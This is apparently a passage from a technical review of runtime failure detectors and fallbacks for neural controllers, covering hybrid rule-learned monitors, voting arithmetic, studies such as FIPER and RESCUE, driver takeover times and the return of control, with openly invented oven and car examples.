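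In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) trained and tested a detector on individual moments instead of whole runs. They went through 1,500 simulated rollouts frame by frame, 500 for each of three controllers, and marked where the robot first clearly went wrong. If it recovered and finished the task, they marked the recovery too, so a successful run can contain a period of failure.

Labeling every run this way takes a lot of work, so their method trains on few of these labels. The detector first learns from warning signs in the commands, such as successive plans that disagree or movements that are unusually small or large. People then label only the runs for which its predictions are least certain, at most 15% of the runs on the training tasks.

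The researchers measured how often a moment of failure scored higher than a normal moment, and made the same comparison for whole runs. Chance is 50%. For the simplest version of each detector, the results on new tasks were:

| Controller | Moments, SAFE | Moments, FailureSpot | Whole runs, SAFE | Whole runs, FailureSpot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 76.6% | 90.5% | 67.7% | 81.8% |
| π0-FAST | 81.9% | 85.8% | 69.5% | 82.6% |
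| OpenVLA | 64.7% | 63.0% | 54.5% | 50.3% |

FailureSpot was clearly better with π0, but with OpenVLA it did slightly worse than SAFE and was no better than chance at telling failed runs from successful ones. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because OpenVLA outputs only one movement at a time, so there are no overlapping plans to compare and one of the warning signs carries less information.

A detector can classify most moments correctly and still raise the alarm late. If a failure lasts 60 seconds and the detector reacts after 10, it still classifies 50 of the 60 seconds correctly, although the robot may have dropped a glass in the first two. Ma and colleagues therefore also plotted accuracy against the average time of the first alarm, for 15 false-alarm targets. At FailureSpot's most accurate setting, the first alarm came on average shortly before the point people had marked.

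Some researchers count it as an advantage when a detector raises an alarm before anything has visibly gone wrong, because this leaves time to intervene. But such an alarm may be either a correct prediction or a false alarm in a run that later failed for an unrelated reason. Huang and colleagues reported these early alarms separately and gave the detector no credit for them. A tester could distinguish the two by checking how often the same detector raises an alarm at the same stage of successful runs.

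## Combining rules with learned detectors

A hybrid detector combines rules with a learned detector so that each can catch out-of-bounds outputs the other misses. Whether they do depends on how the designer connects them.

### Four designs

In the frozen dish example, the dish touches one of the oven's two air thermometers, so that one reads 215 °C while the other reads 249 °C. Most of the chamber is at 249 °C and rising. The oven's figures are still invented.

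The simplest design lets the rule check and the learned detector each vote on whether to raise an alarm. The rule check averages the two readings, predicts 240 °C one minute ahead and doesn't vote for an alarm. The learned detector is the autoencoder that normally reproduces two nearly equal temperatures. Its error jumps to 289, above its threshold of 25, so it votes for an alarm. The oven stops heating if one vote is enough, but if the designer requires both, it keeps heating and the air passes 250 °C.

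In another design, a rule enforces a hard limit and the learned detector gives warnings inside it. The rule switches the element off when either thermometer reaches 250 °C. The learned detector can only beep, which it does when the readings diverge. If nobody responds, the rule switches the element off a little later, when the thermometer away from the dish reaches 250 °C. A false alarm from the learned detector causes a beep but doesn't ruin the meal, so its threshold can be low. However, the learned detector gives no protection from a hazard that the rule can't detect, such as plastic trays, unless somebody responds to the beep.

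A maker can also use learning only in the factory. A program goes through recordings of thousands of bakes, some of them burnt, and finds that many of the burnt ones followed a sudden drop in one thermometer's reading. The maker turns this into a rule that raises an alarm if a reading falls by more than 20 degrees in a minute while the door is shut. When the dish touches the probe, the reading falls by 34 degrees, and the oven needs only two comparisons to raise the alarm. An engineer can read the rule and correct it before the oven goes on sale, but it covers only the kinds of trouble in the recordings.

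Finally, a slower model can back up a fast detector. Suppose the oven has a camera, and a large model takes five seconds to interpret each picture. The model can check a picture after each alarm. For example, the fast detector reacts to the diverging thermometers at 18:40:00, and the model finds the dish against the probe and confirms the alarm at 18:40:05. The model can also check a picture every half minute for problems that the fast detector misses, such as the plastic trays.

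A second detector used as a lookout can only add alarms, while one used as a reviewer can only remove them. Reviewing reduces false alarms, but it delays real ones and may discard some of them. A five-second delay hardly matters for an oven, but a car at 30 m/s travels 150 m in that time. A carmaker could have the car slow down at the first alarm and use the review only to decide whether it should stop.

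### What a vote gains and costs

Suppose two detectors each catch 90% of breaches and give false alarms in 5% of normal runs, and their mistakes are independent. If either may trigger the alarm, a breach gets through only when both miss it, which happens in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. A normal run stays free of alarms only if both detectors stay silent, which has a chance of 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%. If both must agree, the detection rates multiply, and so do the false-alarm rates. The last column assumes 100 breaches in a million runs:

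| | Breaches caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 90% | 5% | about 1 in 560 |
| Either may trigger | 99% | 9.75% | about 1 in 990 |
| Both must trigger | 81% | 0.25% | about 1 in 32 |

The same arithmetic applies to the slower model. A lookout gives the rates for "either", and a reviewer gives the rates for "both".

These figures are too optimistic when the detectors share a sensor or a cause of error. Suppose both detectors miss 8 of every 100 breaches because a dish rests against the one probe they both read. Each detector also misses 2 other breaches, independently, so each still catches 90% on its own. Accepting an alarm from either detector catches only about 92%, because both miss the same 8.

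The same applies to false alarms. If a burst of steam causes 4 of the 5 percentage points in both detectors, requiring both to agree leaves a false-alarm rate of about 4%, instead of the 0.25% expected if their false alarms were independent. Testers have to run the combination on the same events, because separate tests would still show 90% detection and 5% false alarms for each detector and would not reveal this.

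A vote should also be compared with lowering the threshold of a single detector, which is much simpler. A second detector is worth adding only if the pair catches more breaches than the single detector at the same false-alarm rate.

### FIPER

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) tested voting in detail in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*. Their detector, FIPER, monitors robot controllers that start each plan from random noise. It raises an alarm only if the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its plans show no clear course of action.

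FIPER measures unfamiliarity by random network distillation, one of the scores that Xu and colleagues tested. If *g* is the fixed random network and *f* is the one that learned to copy it on successful runs, the score is the distance between their outputs:

*s* = ‖*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)‖.

Here *z* is the controller's internal summary of its camera images and joint positions. In an invented example with two outputs, *g* gives (0.3, 0.8) for a familiar scene and *f* gives (0.3, 0.7), so the score is 0.1. For an unfamiliar scene, *g* gives (0.9, −0.4) and *f* gives (0.1, 0.2), so the score is √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1.

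According to Römer and colleagues, unusual values in the controller's summary are a better sign of coming failure than unusual values in the raw images. They also say that *f* can learn from a small number of runs when it reads the summary, because the controller has already learned to extract the useful features.

The other score is the entropy of the planned actions. FIPER has the controller produce many plans for the same moment and sorts the planned hand positions into bins. If a share *p* of the plans falls into a bin, the entropy is

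*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

summed over the bins. Suppose there are 16 plans and eight bins from left to right. If eight plans go to the far left and eight to the far right, perhaps to pass an obstacle on either side, the entropy is 1 bit. If every bin contains two plans, the entropy is 3 bits. The robot has two clear options in one case and no clear intention in the other. The standard deviation would rank them the wrong way round, at 3.5 bins for the two clear options and 2.3 for the even spread.

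FIPER calculates the entropy separately for each future movement in the plan and adds up the results. It then sums each of the two scores over a short window of recent steps, so that one odd image or one undecided moment has little effect. It raises an alarm only when both sums are above their thresholds.

The test covered five tasks, three in simulation and two on real robots. To provoke failures, the researchers changed things such as the size of the blocks, the shape of the T or the starting position of the chair. They set the thresholds from 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. Balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 50%, was as follows:

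| Task | Unfamiliarity alone | Entropy alone | Both required (FIPER) | Best of four other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort two blocks into boxes | 59% | 65% | 66% | 67% |
| Stack three blocks | 70% | 73% | 73% | 75% |
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 55% | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| Fold a rope into a pretzel (real) | 72% | 82% | 85% | 67% |
| Push a chair into place (real) | 80% | 80% | 96% | 92% |
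| Average | 67% | 74% | 78% | 69% |

FIPER has the best average, and the best other detector varies from task to task. But the vote improved on entropy alone by 16 percentage points on the chair task and by only 3 at most on the other four tasks. It also detected failures later. In failed runs, the first alarm came on average after 30% of the maximum running time, compared with 25% for entropy alone and 18% for unfamiliarity alone.

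Römer and colleagues then varied the voting rule and used three types of threshold. A time-varying threshold is set separately for each moment of a run, and a constant threshold is set from the peak scores of whole runs. A band follows the average score over time at a fixed confidence level for the whole run.

| Threshold | Both required: failures caught | Both required: successes passed | Either accepted: failures caught | Either accepted: successes passed |
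|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-varying | 91% | 65% | 100% | 5% |
| Constant | 59% | 87% | 93% | 43% |
| Band | 72% | 84% | 98% | 18% |

With time-varying thresholds, stopping a run when either alarm fired caught every failure but also stopped 95% of the successful runs, which makes the detector useless. It is fairer to compare settings that catch about the same number of failures. Requiring both alarms with time-varying thresholds caught 91% of failures and let 65% of successful runs continue, while accepting either with constant thresholds caught 93% but let only 43% continue. Requiring both was clearly better on these tasks. Römer and colleagues still suggest accepting either alarm when a failure could endanger people or damage expensive equipment.

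Even the better setting interrupted 35% of successful runs, although the researchers had aimed for between 1% and 10%. One reason is that a time-varying threshold gives no guarantee for a whole run, because the score can cross it at any step. The successful test runs also included altered scenes. For every detector in the comparison, Römer and colleagues picked the window length and threshold type that did best on the test tasks, so a user who must choose them in advance should expect somewhat worse results.

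Both parts of FIPER are learned, so the test is evidence about voting but not about rules. It also doesn't settle how votes should be combined in general. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm when either of its scores does, which makes sense because on some tasks one of them misses nearly every failure.

### Sentinel's slower partner

Agia describes Sentinel, a 2024 system that pairs two detectors for different kinds of failure. Its consistency score, STAC, detects erratic behaviour, in which successive plans contradict each other. A vision-language model detects a lack of progress, as when a robot moves smoothly but gets no closer to finishing. STAC can't detect this because the plans are consistent. The vision-language model acts as a lookout in the sense above, and requiring both detectors to flag a failure would discard most of what each one finds.

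Römer and colleagues object that vision-language models are slow and detect an error only after it has happened. They also found that STAC detects many failures late and mainly from the length of the run. STAC adds up its scores from the start of a run, and failed runs usually have higher totals because they last longer than successful ones.

A detector model with knowledge of the task would be most useful for catching failures such as a robot stopping halfway or putting the wrong cup in the mixer. But the general-purpose model that Huang and colleagues tried was little better than chance.

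### Rules for position, learning for familiarity

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) presents a better example of a true hybrid, a Collins Aerospace system for an aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and the steering follows this estimate. If the network is wrong, the aircraft can roll off the side of the runway.

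Three conventional monitors estimate the same distance in other ways:

- The preferred monitor adds up the velocities from GPS.
- A conventional vision program finds the painted line by its edges. It replaces GPS when that is missing or less accurate, and it also corrects the GPS position.
- An inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, and the system uses it only when the other two are unavailable.

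The order makes sense because errors in an inertial estimate grow quickly. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² puts the position estimate off by 0.5 m after 10 seconds and 18 m after a minute.

A hand-specified program checks the aircraft's current position and the point where it would stop against limits, then commands normal speed, slow or halt. Slowing first avoids many unnecessary stops. At half the speed, an aircraft needs only a quarter of the distance to stop, which gives the network time to improve its estimate and the monitors time to reduce their uncertainty.

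The learned part is a monitor that checks whether the camera images resemble the training data. The system uses it only to decide whether the aircraft may recover from a temporary slowdown or halt, not to slow or stop the aircraft. Suppose the network was trained on morning images and lets the aircraft drift left in afternoon light. The GPS monitor detects the drift, and the system slows the aircraft. If the images still don't resemble the training data, the aircraft stays slow.

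This limits the damage the learned monitor can do. If it wrongly accepts the images, the aircraft speeds up, and the position monitors can intervene again. If it wrongly rejects them, the aircraft stays slow or stationary for too long. This can cause harm on a runway, where another aircraft may need to land, and Cofer lists avoiding unnecessary stops among the goals. Lan calls the whole approach rule-based, which fairly describes the part that keeps the aircraft on the runway.

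To test the system, the developers deliberately used badly trained networks. One had learned only from morning images and drove at 16:00, and another had learned only from afternoon images and drove at noon. Both times, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The project's website, Assured Autonomy, has videos of the demonstration on Boeing's taxiing platform. The demonstration shows that the design can work, but neither source gives the number of runs, false alarms or missed events needed to judge how often it does.

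### Learning the rules beforehand

In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, He, Schumann and Yu apply learning to a similar taxiing network before the aircraft operates. A statistical program runs many simulated taxiing trips and learns where the network does well or badly. It chooses each new trip to be as informative as possible, which usually means close to the boundary between success and failure. Engineers then use the results to write rules in temporal logic, and only these rules run on the aircraft.

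In the program's analysis, about half the trips stayed within 40 feet of the centreline, and almost none stayed within 30 feet. With the 40-foot limit, the success rate was satisfactory only between about 9:00 and 13:00. Earlier images were darker than the training images, and later ones showed the aircraft's own shadow. An engineer could turn this result into a simple rule, such as forbidding the network to steer after 13:00. The choice of limit needs other evidence, because a high enough limit would count every trip as a success, including those that left the runway.

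The benefit of learning is clearer for dirt on the camera lens. A rule that raised an alarm for any large spot would give many false alarms, because the network still performs acceptably with dirt in most parts of the image. The program identified spots near the horizon or close to the front wheel as dangerous. The resulting check locates each spot with conventional methods, weights it by the risk in that part of the image and raises an alarm only if the total stays high. Nobody could have chosen those weights without testing this particular network, and they may be wrong for its next version. He and colleagues report no detection or false-alarm rates.

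Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, do report results for rules that a program learned. Their system, REGUARD, protects neural controllers in computer networks. One chooses the quality of streamed video, one sets how fast a computer sends data, and one assigns jobs to servers. REGUARD works like this:

1. It searches for conditions in which the controller does much worse than the best of several conventional programs under the same conditions. This avoids blaming the controller for an outage in which every program would fail.
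2. It compares the controller with the successful program and marks the states in which the controller was too aggressive or too cautious.
3. It learns rules that recognise those states by thresholds on a few readings, such as "the load is below the lowest quarter of normal values".
4. During operation, a matching rule tells the controller to back off or push harder by a limited amount. If no rule matches, the controller's command goes through unchanged.
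5. The search starts again with the protected controller, and REGUARD relearns all the rules from the old and new cases together.

The rules can expose a fault that a person would understand at once. In the conditions that REGUARD found, the job-assigning controller sent 76% of jobs to one slow server, although at least one fast server was idle at 98% of its decisions. The learned rule applies when the job is small, the load is uneven, the slow server has a backlog and a fast server has room. Further rules then make fast servers available for the job.

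The first round of rules removed between 79% and 85% of the performance gap on the three controllers. After three rounds, the average gap that a new search could find for the data-sending controller had fallen from 63.8% to 3.8%. The rules also slightly improved performance in normal conditions, whereas retraining the controllers on difficult cases tended to make it worse. The rules added little time to each decision, which for the data-sending controller rose from 41% to about half of the available 10 milliseconds.

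These results are strong, but they concern performance, and a slow video doesn't violate an operating bound. The method also needs a conventional program that succeeds where the network fails. For the oven, that program could be an ordinary thermostat, and REGUARD could search for simulated bakes that the thermostat completes but the network burns. If the thermostat reads the same cold probe, however, it would burn the bread too, and the search would find no mistakes for REGUARD to learn from.

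### Which part should have the last word

A learned detector shouldn't be able to cancel an alarm from a rule that guards a hard limit. If the air reaches 250 °C, the oven must switch off, even if a learned detector raises no alarm because it was trained on a hundred similar bakes. A vote that requires both to raise an alarm breaks this principle, because the rule can't switch the oven off alone. Such a vote is acceptable in FIPER, which predicts whether a robot will finish its task, because a missed failure there usually means a dropped block.

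If the learned part can only add alarms, the combination catches every breach that the rule would catch on its own. The extra alarms are harmless only if the response to an alarm is always safe. It nearly always is for an oven, but braking can be the wrong response for a car that is leaving its lane.

In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025), Chen, Xiao and colleagues simulated openpilot with errors in its network's estimates of the distance ahead, the curve of the road or both. Without protection, every run ended in an accident. They then added several kinds of protection.

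The automatic emergency brake is a rule check. It divides the distance to the car ahead by the closing speed and brakes when the resulting time is too short. The simulated driver reacts after 2.5 seconds. The range check copies the acceleration limits in openpilot's firmware. The learned protection is a small network that predicts the right pedal and steering commands. It takes over when its accumulated disagreement with openpilot becomes too large. The shares of accidents prevented were:

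| Protection | Wrong distance | Wrong curve | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency brake with its own sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Emergency brake with the wrong data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Learned protection | 33% | 40% | 23% |
| Driver | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Driver and range check | 45% | 46% | 38% |
| Driver, range check and brake with its own sensor | 100% | 53% | 52% |
| Driver, range check and brake with the wrong data | 51% | 47% | 50% |

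In the first column, the same braking rule prevented every accident when it used distance measurements from a separate sensor, but only 19% when it used the faulty estimate.

The learned protection did poorly even though Chen and colleagues gave it correct sensor data. In runs with a wrong distance, it reduced front collisions to 2%, but in 66% the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it. This is weak evidence against learned detectors in general, because they built a basic one for comparison. The test also doesn't separate detection from response, so the network may have detected the error in time and then steered badly.

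When both estimates were wrong, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, and adding the other two protections lowered this to between 50% and 52%. Chen and colleagues explain that the emergency brake had the highest priority and overrode the driver, who could have steered to safety.

Their own figures make this explanation doubtful. Adding only the range check to the driver lowered the share to 38%, and then adding the brake raised it again. They didn't test the driver and the brake without the range check, so the brake's part in the decline is unclear. The figures do show that a protection that helps alone can make the whole system worse, and that a fixed order of priority doesn't suit every kind of failure.

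A designer can avoid some conflicts by letting each part control a different action. For example, an emergency brake could control only speed and leave the steering to the driver. The two can still conflict, because hard braking uses up tyre grip that the driver may need for steering.

### Where comparisons are missing

The runway experiment in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* comes closest to a direct comparison. A network had to find the runway in simulated photos taken during landing and was wrong in 20% of 2,212 photos. A rule check rejected a photo if the aircraft's position or angle was outside the intended approach, for example more than 3 nautical miles away. One learned detector compared simple properties of the photo, such as brightness, with those of the training photos. Another compared the network's internal values with those recorded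 during correct detections. The combinations rejected a photo if any of their component checks did.

The paper gives its rates as shares of all photos. Dividing them by the number of wrong and correct outputs gives:

| Detectors | Wrong outputs caught | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Rule check | 23% | 20% |
| Learned, photo | 20% | 19% |
| Learned, internal values | 20% | 8% |
| Rule check and photo | 37% | 34% |
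| Rule check and internal values | 37% | 25% |
| Both learned detectors | 35% | 25% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

The combinations' results are close to what the voting arithmetic predicts. Three independent detectors with these rates would together catch 51% of the wrong outputs and reject 40% of the correct ones. The paper concludes that the detectors complement each other, which is true in the sense that they combine much as independent detectors would.

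However, independence is of little use if the detectors are weak. All three together reject 41% of the photos and catch 48% of the wrong outputs, not much more than the 41% that rejecting as many photos at random would catch. The rule check alone barely beats chance. It is meant to detect flights outside the intended conditions, where the network often works anyway. According to the paper, the rate of unnecessary rejections is too high for a safety-critical system.

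The ranking also changes with the conditions, so a designer who had tested only on clean photos would have preferred a detector that fails on noisy ones. When the researchers added light random noise to the photos, the detector that checks the photo caught all the wrong outputs, but it also rejected almost every photo that the network handled correctly. The detector that reads internal values caught only 12% of the wrong outputs.

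This experiment tests how a network interprets photos and includes no commands, moving aircraft or detection delay. The tests of controllers have other limitations. FIPER's test includes no rules, and the two taxiing projects report no error rates. Hè and colleagues compare their rules with retraining, but not with a learned detector that runs during operation. Chen and colleagues count accidents but don't report how often each protection would interrupt a normal drive.

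None of these tests compares how many breaches of an operating bound a rule check, a learned detector and a hybrid catch in time on the same neural controller. For the oven, such a test would need to run all three detectors on the same recorded bakes, including some in which the air exceeded 250 °C, with thresholds that gave each detector the same number of false alarms. It would also need bakes with a hazard that the rule designers and network trainers had not been told about.

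## What the machine does after an alarm

Whether an alarm prevents harm depends on the fallback that takes over from the network, so a detector that is good enough for one machine may be useless for another. Even an early alarm may not help if the fallback is slow, and a false alarm can cause an accident if the fallback is risky.

### The time budget

An alarm comes in time if

detection delay + switching time + fallback time < time to harm.

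The time to harm runs from the start of the triggering event to when harm would occur without intervention. The switching time is how long the fallback takes to gain control. The fallback time is how long before the expected harm the fallback must start acting to prevent it.

Suppose the air in the hypothetical oven passes 250 °C and the door seal can withstand 30 seconds above that temperature. The power switch takes 0.1 seconds to cut the current, and the air takes another 15 seconds to fall below 250 °C. The detector therefore has 14.9 seconds to raise the alarm, about half the seal's limit.

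Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s is 90 m from a parked lorry. If it can brake at 7 m/s², it needs 64 m to stop, so the brakes must act within the next 26 m. That leaves 0.9 seconds for detection and switching. A robot arm moving at 1 m/s towards a worker 0.2 m away has even less time. If it can brake at 5 m/s², it needs 0.1 m to stop, which leaves 0.1 seconds.

| Machine and fallback | Detection delay | Switching time | Fallback time | Total | Time to harm |
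|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oven, element off | 12 s | 0.1 s | 15 s | 27.1 s | 30 s |
| Car, automatic braking | 0.4 s | 0.2 s | 2.1 s | 2.7 s | 3.0 s |
| Car, driver brakes | 0.4 s | 2.7 s | 2.1 s | 5.2 s | 3.0 s |
| Robot arm, automatic stop | 0.05 s | 0.02 s | 0.1 s | 0.17 s | 0.2 s |

The driver's 2.7 seconds is an average from studies, but the other figures are invented. The surgical robot's wrist-camera detector has an average delay of 0.98 seconds, which would be short enough for the oven but too long for the car or the arm.

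A designer can also gain time by slowing the machine down. At 0.5 m/s, the arm would reach the worker after 0.4 seconds and would have to start braking only 0.05 seconds before that. This leaves 0.35 seconds for detection and switching, more than three times as long as at full speed.

### Choosing a response

The patent from Apex Artificial Intelligence Industries lists several responses to a triggering event. None of them is safe for every machine:

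| Response | Safe for | Unsafe for |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over to a person | An oven, if the cook is in the kitchen | A robot arm 0.2 seconds away from a worker |
| Switch to a backup network | A refrigerator, after someone has tampered with the first network | A car with low sun in its camera, if both networks rely on that camera |
| Run an emergency procedure | A fighter aircraft that rolls level and pulls up | A kitchen robot that opens its gripper while carrying boiling water |
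| Stop | An oven | A walking robot |
| Retrain the network | A voice assistant that misunderstands an accent | A moving car |

A backup network helps when something has damaged or altered only the working network. In one of the patent's designs, the machine trains the backup whenever it trains the working network, so both can learn the same errors. In the frozen dish example, a backup that reads the same cold probe would also output 300 °C.

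Retraining takes too long to correct the present command, so something else has to control the machine in the meantime. In the patent, the backup can run while the faulty network retrains. The patent also describes combinations in which a backup network or an emergency procedure takes over first, and then a person does. This gives the person more time, provided the backup or procedure is safe on its own until then.

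### Machines that can't simply stop

Cutting the power to a fixed robot arm is usually safe if brakes lock the joints. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* points out that a walking humanoid would fall if its power were cut, and the fall could cause more harm than the hazard that prompted the stop. If a humanoid 1.7 m tall toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the ground at about 7 m/s, compared with the speed limit of about 0.5 m/s worked out earlier for an arm that might strike a person's chest.

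A walking robot therefore has to keep its motors powered until it is stable and at rest. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*, part of the manual for a legged robot, tells users to allow up to about 1 m for a safety stop on flat ground, and more on slopes. A safety stop may not protect a person standing half a metre in front of the robot.

The fallback also has to keep the robot balanced, which is much harder than switching off an oven. If the faulty network controls balance, the robot needs a separate way to balance. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* will cover machines that could become unstable without power, but it is still a committee draft. It also applies only to industrial workplaces that the public can't freely enter, so it won't cover a humanoid in a home.

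### How long drivers take

In many cars, the fallback is the driver. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how people take back control from an automated car. It measures takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate action, such as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees.

An earlier analysis, cited in later work, found that drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over, with individual study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Four manufacturers reported 1,143 takeovers that averaged 1.14 seconds, but most of those drivers were probably trained test drivers. In most studies, a minority of drivers took much longer than average, so a warning time based on the average would be too short for them.

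Recommended warning times range from 5 to 15 seconds. In the studies that allow a comparison, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to respond, and the recommended time left them another 6 seconds to deal with the situation. At 30 m/s, a car covers about 260 m in those 8.65 seconds. Even SelfOracle's six seconds of warning, achieved under favourable conditions, would be shorter than that. However, Liang and colleagues also found that if a warning comes too early, drivers may take it for a false alarm.

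A driver who has started to respond may not yet have the car under control. In a simulator study with 540 takeovers, *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to press the takeover button and another 3.89 seconds to regain control. The slowest regained control 21.2 seconds after pressing it. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites a study in which some drivers braked but did nothing else to avoid a collision. It also cites researchers who recommend that in some situations the car stop by itself without asking the driver to take over.

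A fast takeover can be a bad sign, because the driver may take control before looking back at the road. In *How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers’ Takeover*, between 18% and 26% of participants did this. The share fell below 3% when the system had asked them beforehand to monitor the road.

Some cars give drivers too little warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes closed-track tests of two driver-assistance systems. When the cars drifted out of their lane in fast bends, the warning came only 0.42 to 0.79 seconds before they crossed the line, and the lane-keeping function switched off at the same moment.

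Li and colleagues conclude that drivers need at least 4.12 seconds to take over speed control and 1.87 seconds to take over steering. The steering figure is doubtful because it is the sum of two times, neither of which measures how long a driver takes to react to a warning. The first is the 0.47 seconds of warning that one of the cars happened to give, and the second is the 1.40 seconds that typically remained before a collision when the test drivers took over.

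They also describe a real crash, from October 2022, in which a car entered a motorway exit without slowing down. It gave no warning at any point:

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 111 km/h | The system stops steering |
| 1.75 | 111 km/h | The system switches off completely, and the car leaves its lane |
| 0.75 | 104 km/h | The driver brakes and steers |
| 0 | 87 km/h | The car hits the guardrail |

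The driver acted 1.65 seconds after the steering stopped. A driver who took the average 2.72 seconds would have acted after the impact, even if warned the moment the steering stopped.

*Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* says drivers must never rely on the car to maintain an action, such as steering. After a supervised car releases the wheel, an attentive driver usually has several seconds to respond on a straight road, but has to be ready to steer immediately in a bend.

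### Returning control to the network

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) reports that the fallback in a traditional Simplex system stays in control permanently after an alarm. This is safe, but the machine may never finish its task if the fallback shuts it down. Most designs therefore need a rule for returning control to the neural controller.

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched systems, which return control as soon as the alarm condition clears, from latched systems, which wait for a separate release condition. That condition could be a fixed delay, a particular machine state or a reset by a person.

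Suppose the oven's air warms by 0.1 °C a second while the network is in control and cools at the same rate with the element off. If the oven turns the element off above 250 °C and returns control to the network at 250 °C, the element can switch off and on again every two seconds, or 1,800 times an hour. Hobbs and colleagues warn that this rapid switching, called chatter, can wear out actuators, interrupt other equipment and make a ride unpleasant for passengers.

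Using separate thresholds for leaving neural control and returning to it, known as hysteresis, prevents chatter. If the oven switches off at 250 °C and returns control at 240 °C, it takes 100 seconds to cool and 100 seconds to warm up again, so it switches off only 18 times an hour.

Even with hysteresis, the network outputs 300 °C each time it regains control if a frozen dish is still touching the probe. The maker could add a rule that keeps the oven off after three alarms in an hour until somebody resets it, and that person may find the dish first. Holding the alarm works only if the fallback can continue indefinitely. An aircraft can't pull up forever, so Auto GCAS ends its manoeuvre as soon as the aircraft is clear of the ground.

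Phan and colleagues propose two stricter conditions for returning control. One requires the machine to be more than a set distance from any state where the network's command would trigger the fallback again. The other requires that no new alarm occur when the network is simulated for a number of steps. For the oven, a five-minute simulation with the correct air temperature would show the air passing 250 °C again, so the element would stay off. A simulation that started from the cold probe's reading could lead to control being wrongly returned.

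Neither the exact distance nor the exact number of steps made much difference in the tests. A poor choice of either shouldn't make the machine unsafe, because the original check keeps running after the network regains control and can trigger the fallback again.

### Testing whether an intervention helps

To know whether acting on an alarm helped, a tester has to know what would have happened without the intervention. Only a simulated robot can repeat exactly the same moment. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) ran two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on simulated tasks and saved the complete state of the simulation and the controller every 8 or 10 steps.

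They then restored these states and tried two responses from each. In one, the controller continued. In the other, the robot first carried out a fixed recovery script. It paused, lowered and opened its gripper if the last gripper command called for this, and drew back before the controller resumed. They ran at least four trials of each response from each state, with small random disturbances. There were 1,562 original runs, of which 262 failed, and 128,340 trials from restored states.

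A state counted as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success was at least 50%. Of the 66 runs that failed in the main test of OpenVLA-OFT, only 14 contained a state from which the controller could recover by continuing. Making the recovery script available as well raised this to 34. In the other 32, neither response met the threshold from any saved state, so even perfect detection would not have made them recoverable with these two responses.

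The same script reduced recoveries in another test, where the researchers had weakened OpenVLA-OFT with strong disturbances. Of 87 failed runs, 51 were recoverable by letting the controller continue, but only 41 with the script. A fallback that works well for one controller or set of conditions may therefore need retesting for another.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated the value of a third response, which is to stop the run, reset everything and start again. They counted a reset as one unit of cost and the time for a typical successful run as 0.1 units. One of their detectors raises an alarm when the robot's hand has hardly moved for a while. From the averages they report, 1,000 attempts with OpenVLA-OFT would give:

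| Result of an alarm | Number of runs | Effect per run | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops a run that would have failed | 121 | Saves 0.09 units | Saves 11 units |
| Stops a run that would have succeeded | 63 | Costs 1.24 units | Costs 78 units |

The detector caught 88% of the failures, but acting on its alarms took more time overall than ignoring them. Stopping a failing run saved only the time left in that run, whereas a false alarm added a reset and another attempt.

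The highest false-alarm rate at which acting breaks even is

*f* = *pdS* / ((1 − *p*)*K*),

where *p* is the share of runs that fail, *d* is the share of failures that the detector catches, *S* is the saving per caught failure and *K* is the cost of a false alarm. Here this gives 0.137 × 0.879 × 0.09 / (0.863 × 1.24), or about 1%. The detector's actual rate was 7.25%. Even a perfect detector that recognised every failure at the start could afford false alarms in only about 3% of successful runs.

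None of the real detectors showed a benefit over never intervening in the main tests, although they scored well on standard measures of accuracy and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons. Using the recovery script instead of a reset reduced the losses from alarms by a factor of 3 to 13, but the alarms were still not clearly worthwhile. On the weakened controllers, which failed more often, a detector similar to SAFE did reduce losses in three of six evaluations.

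These results depend on failures doing little harm. All 262 failed runs failed by running out of time, and the calculation included no damage. If each failure also caused damage equivalent to one reset, and every alarm in a failing run came early enough to prevent it, the break-even rate for the same detector would rise to about 11%, and acting on its alarms would be worthwhile. However, the alarms might not come early enough, since this detector raised them on average at step 133 of 220.

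### Retraining on the machine's own data

The patent from Apex Artificial Intelligence Industries proposes that the machine retrain its own network after an alarm. The network could then adapt to local conditions without the machine sending private data to the manufacturer or waiting for an update. In some versions, a filter stores the network's inputs and outputs only if the output raised no alarm. The patent argues that this makes retraining more efficient because all the new training data is within bounds.

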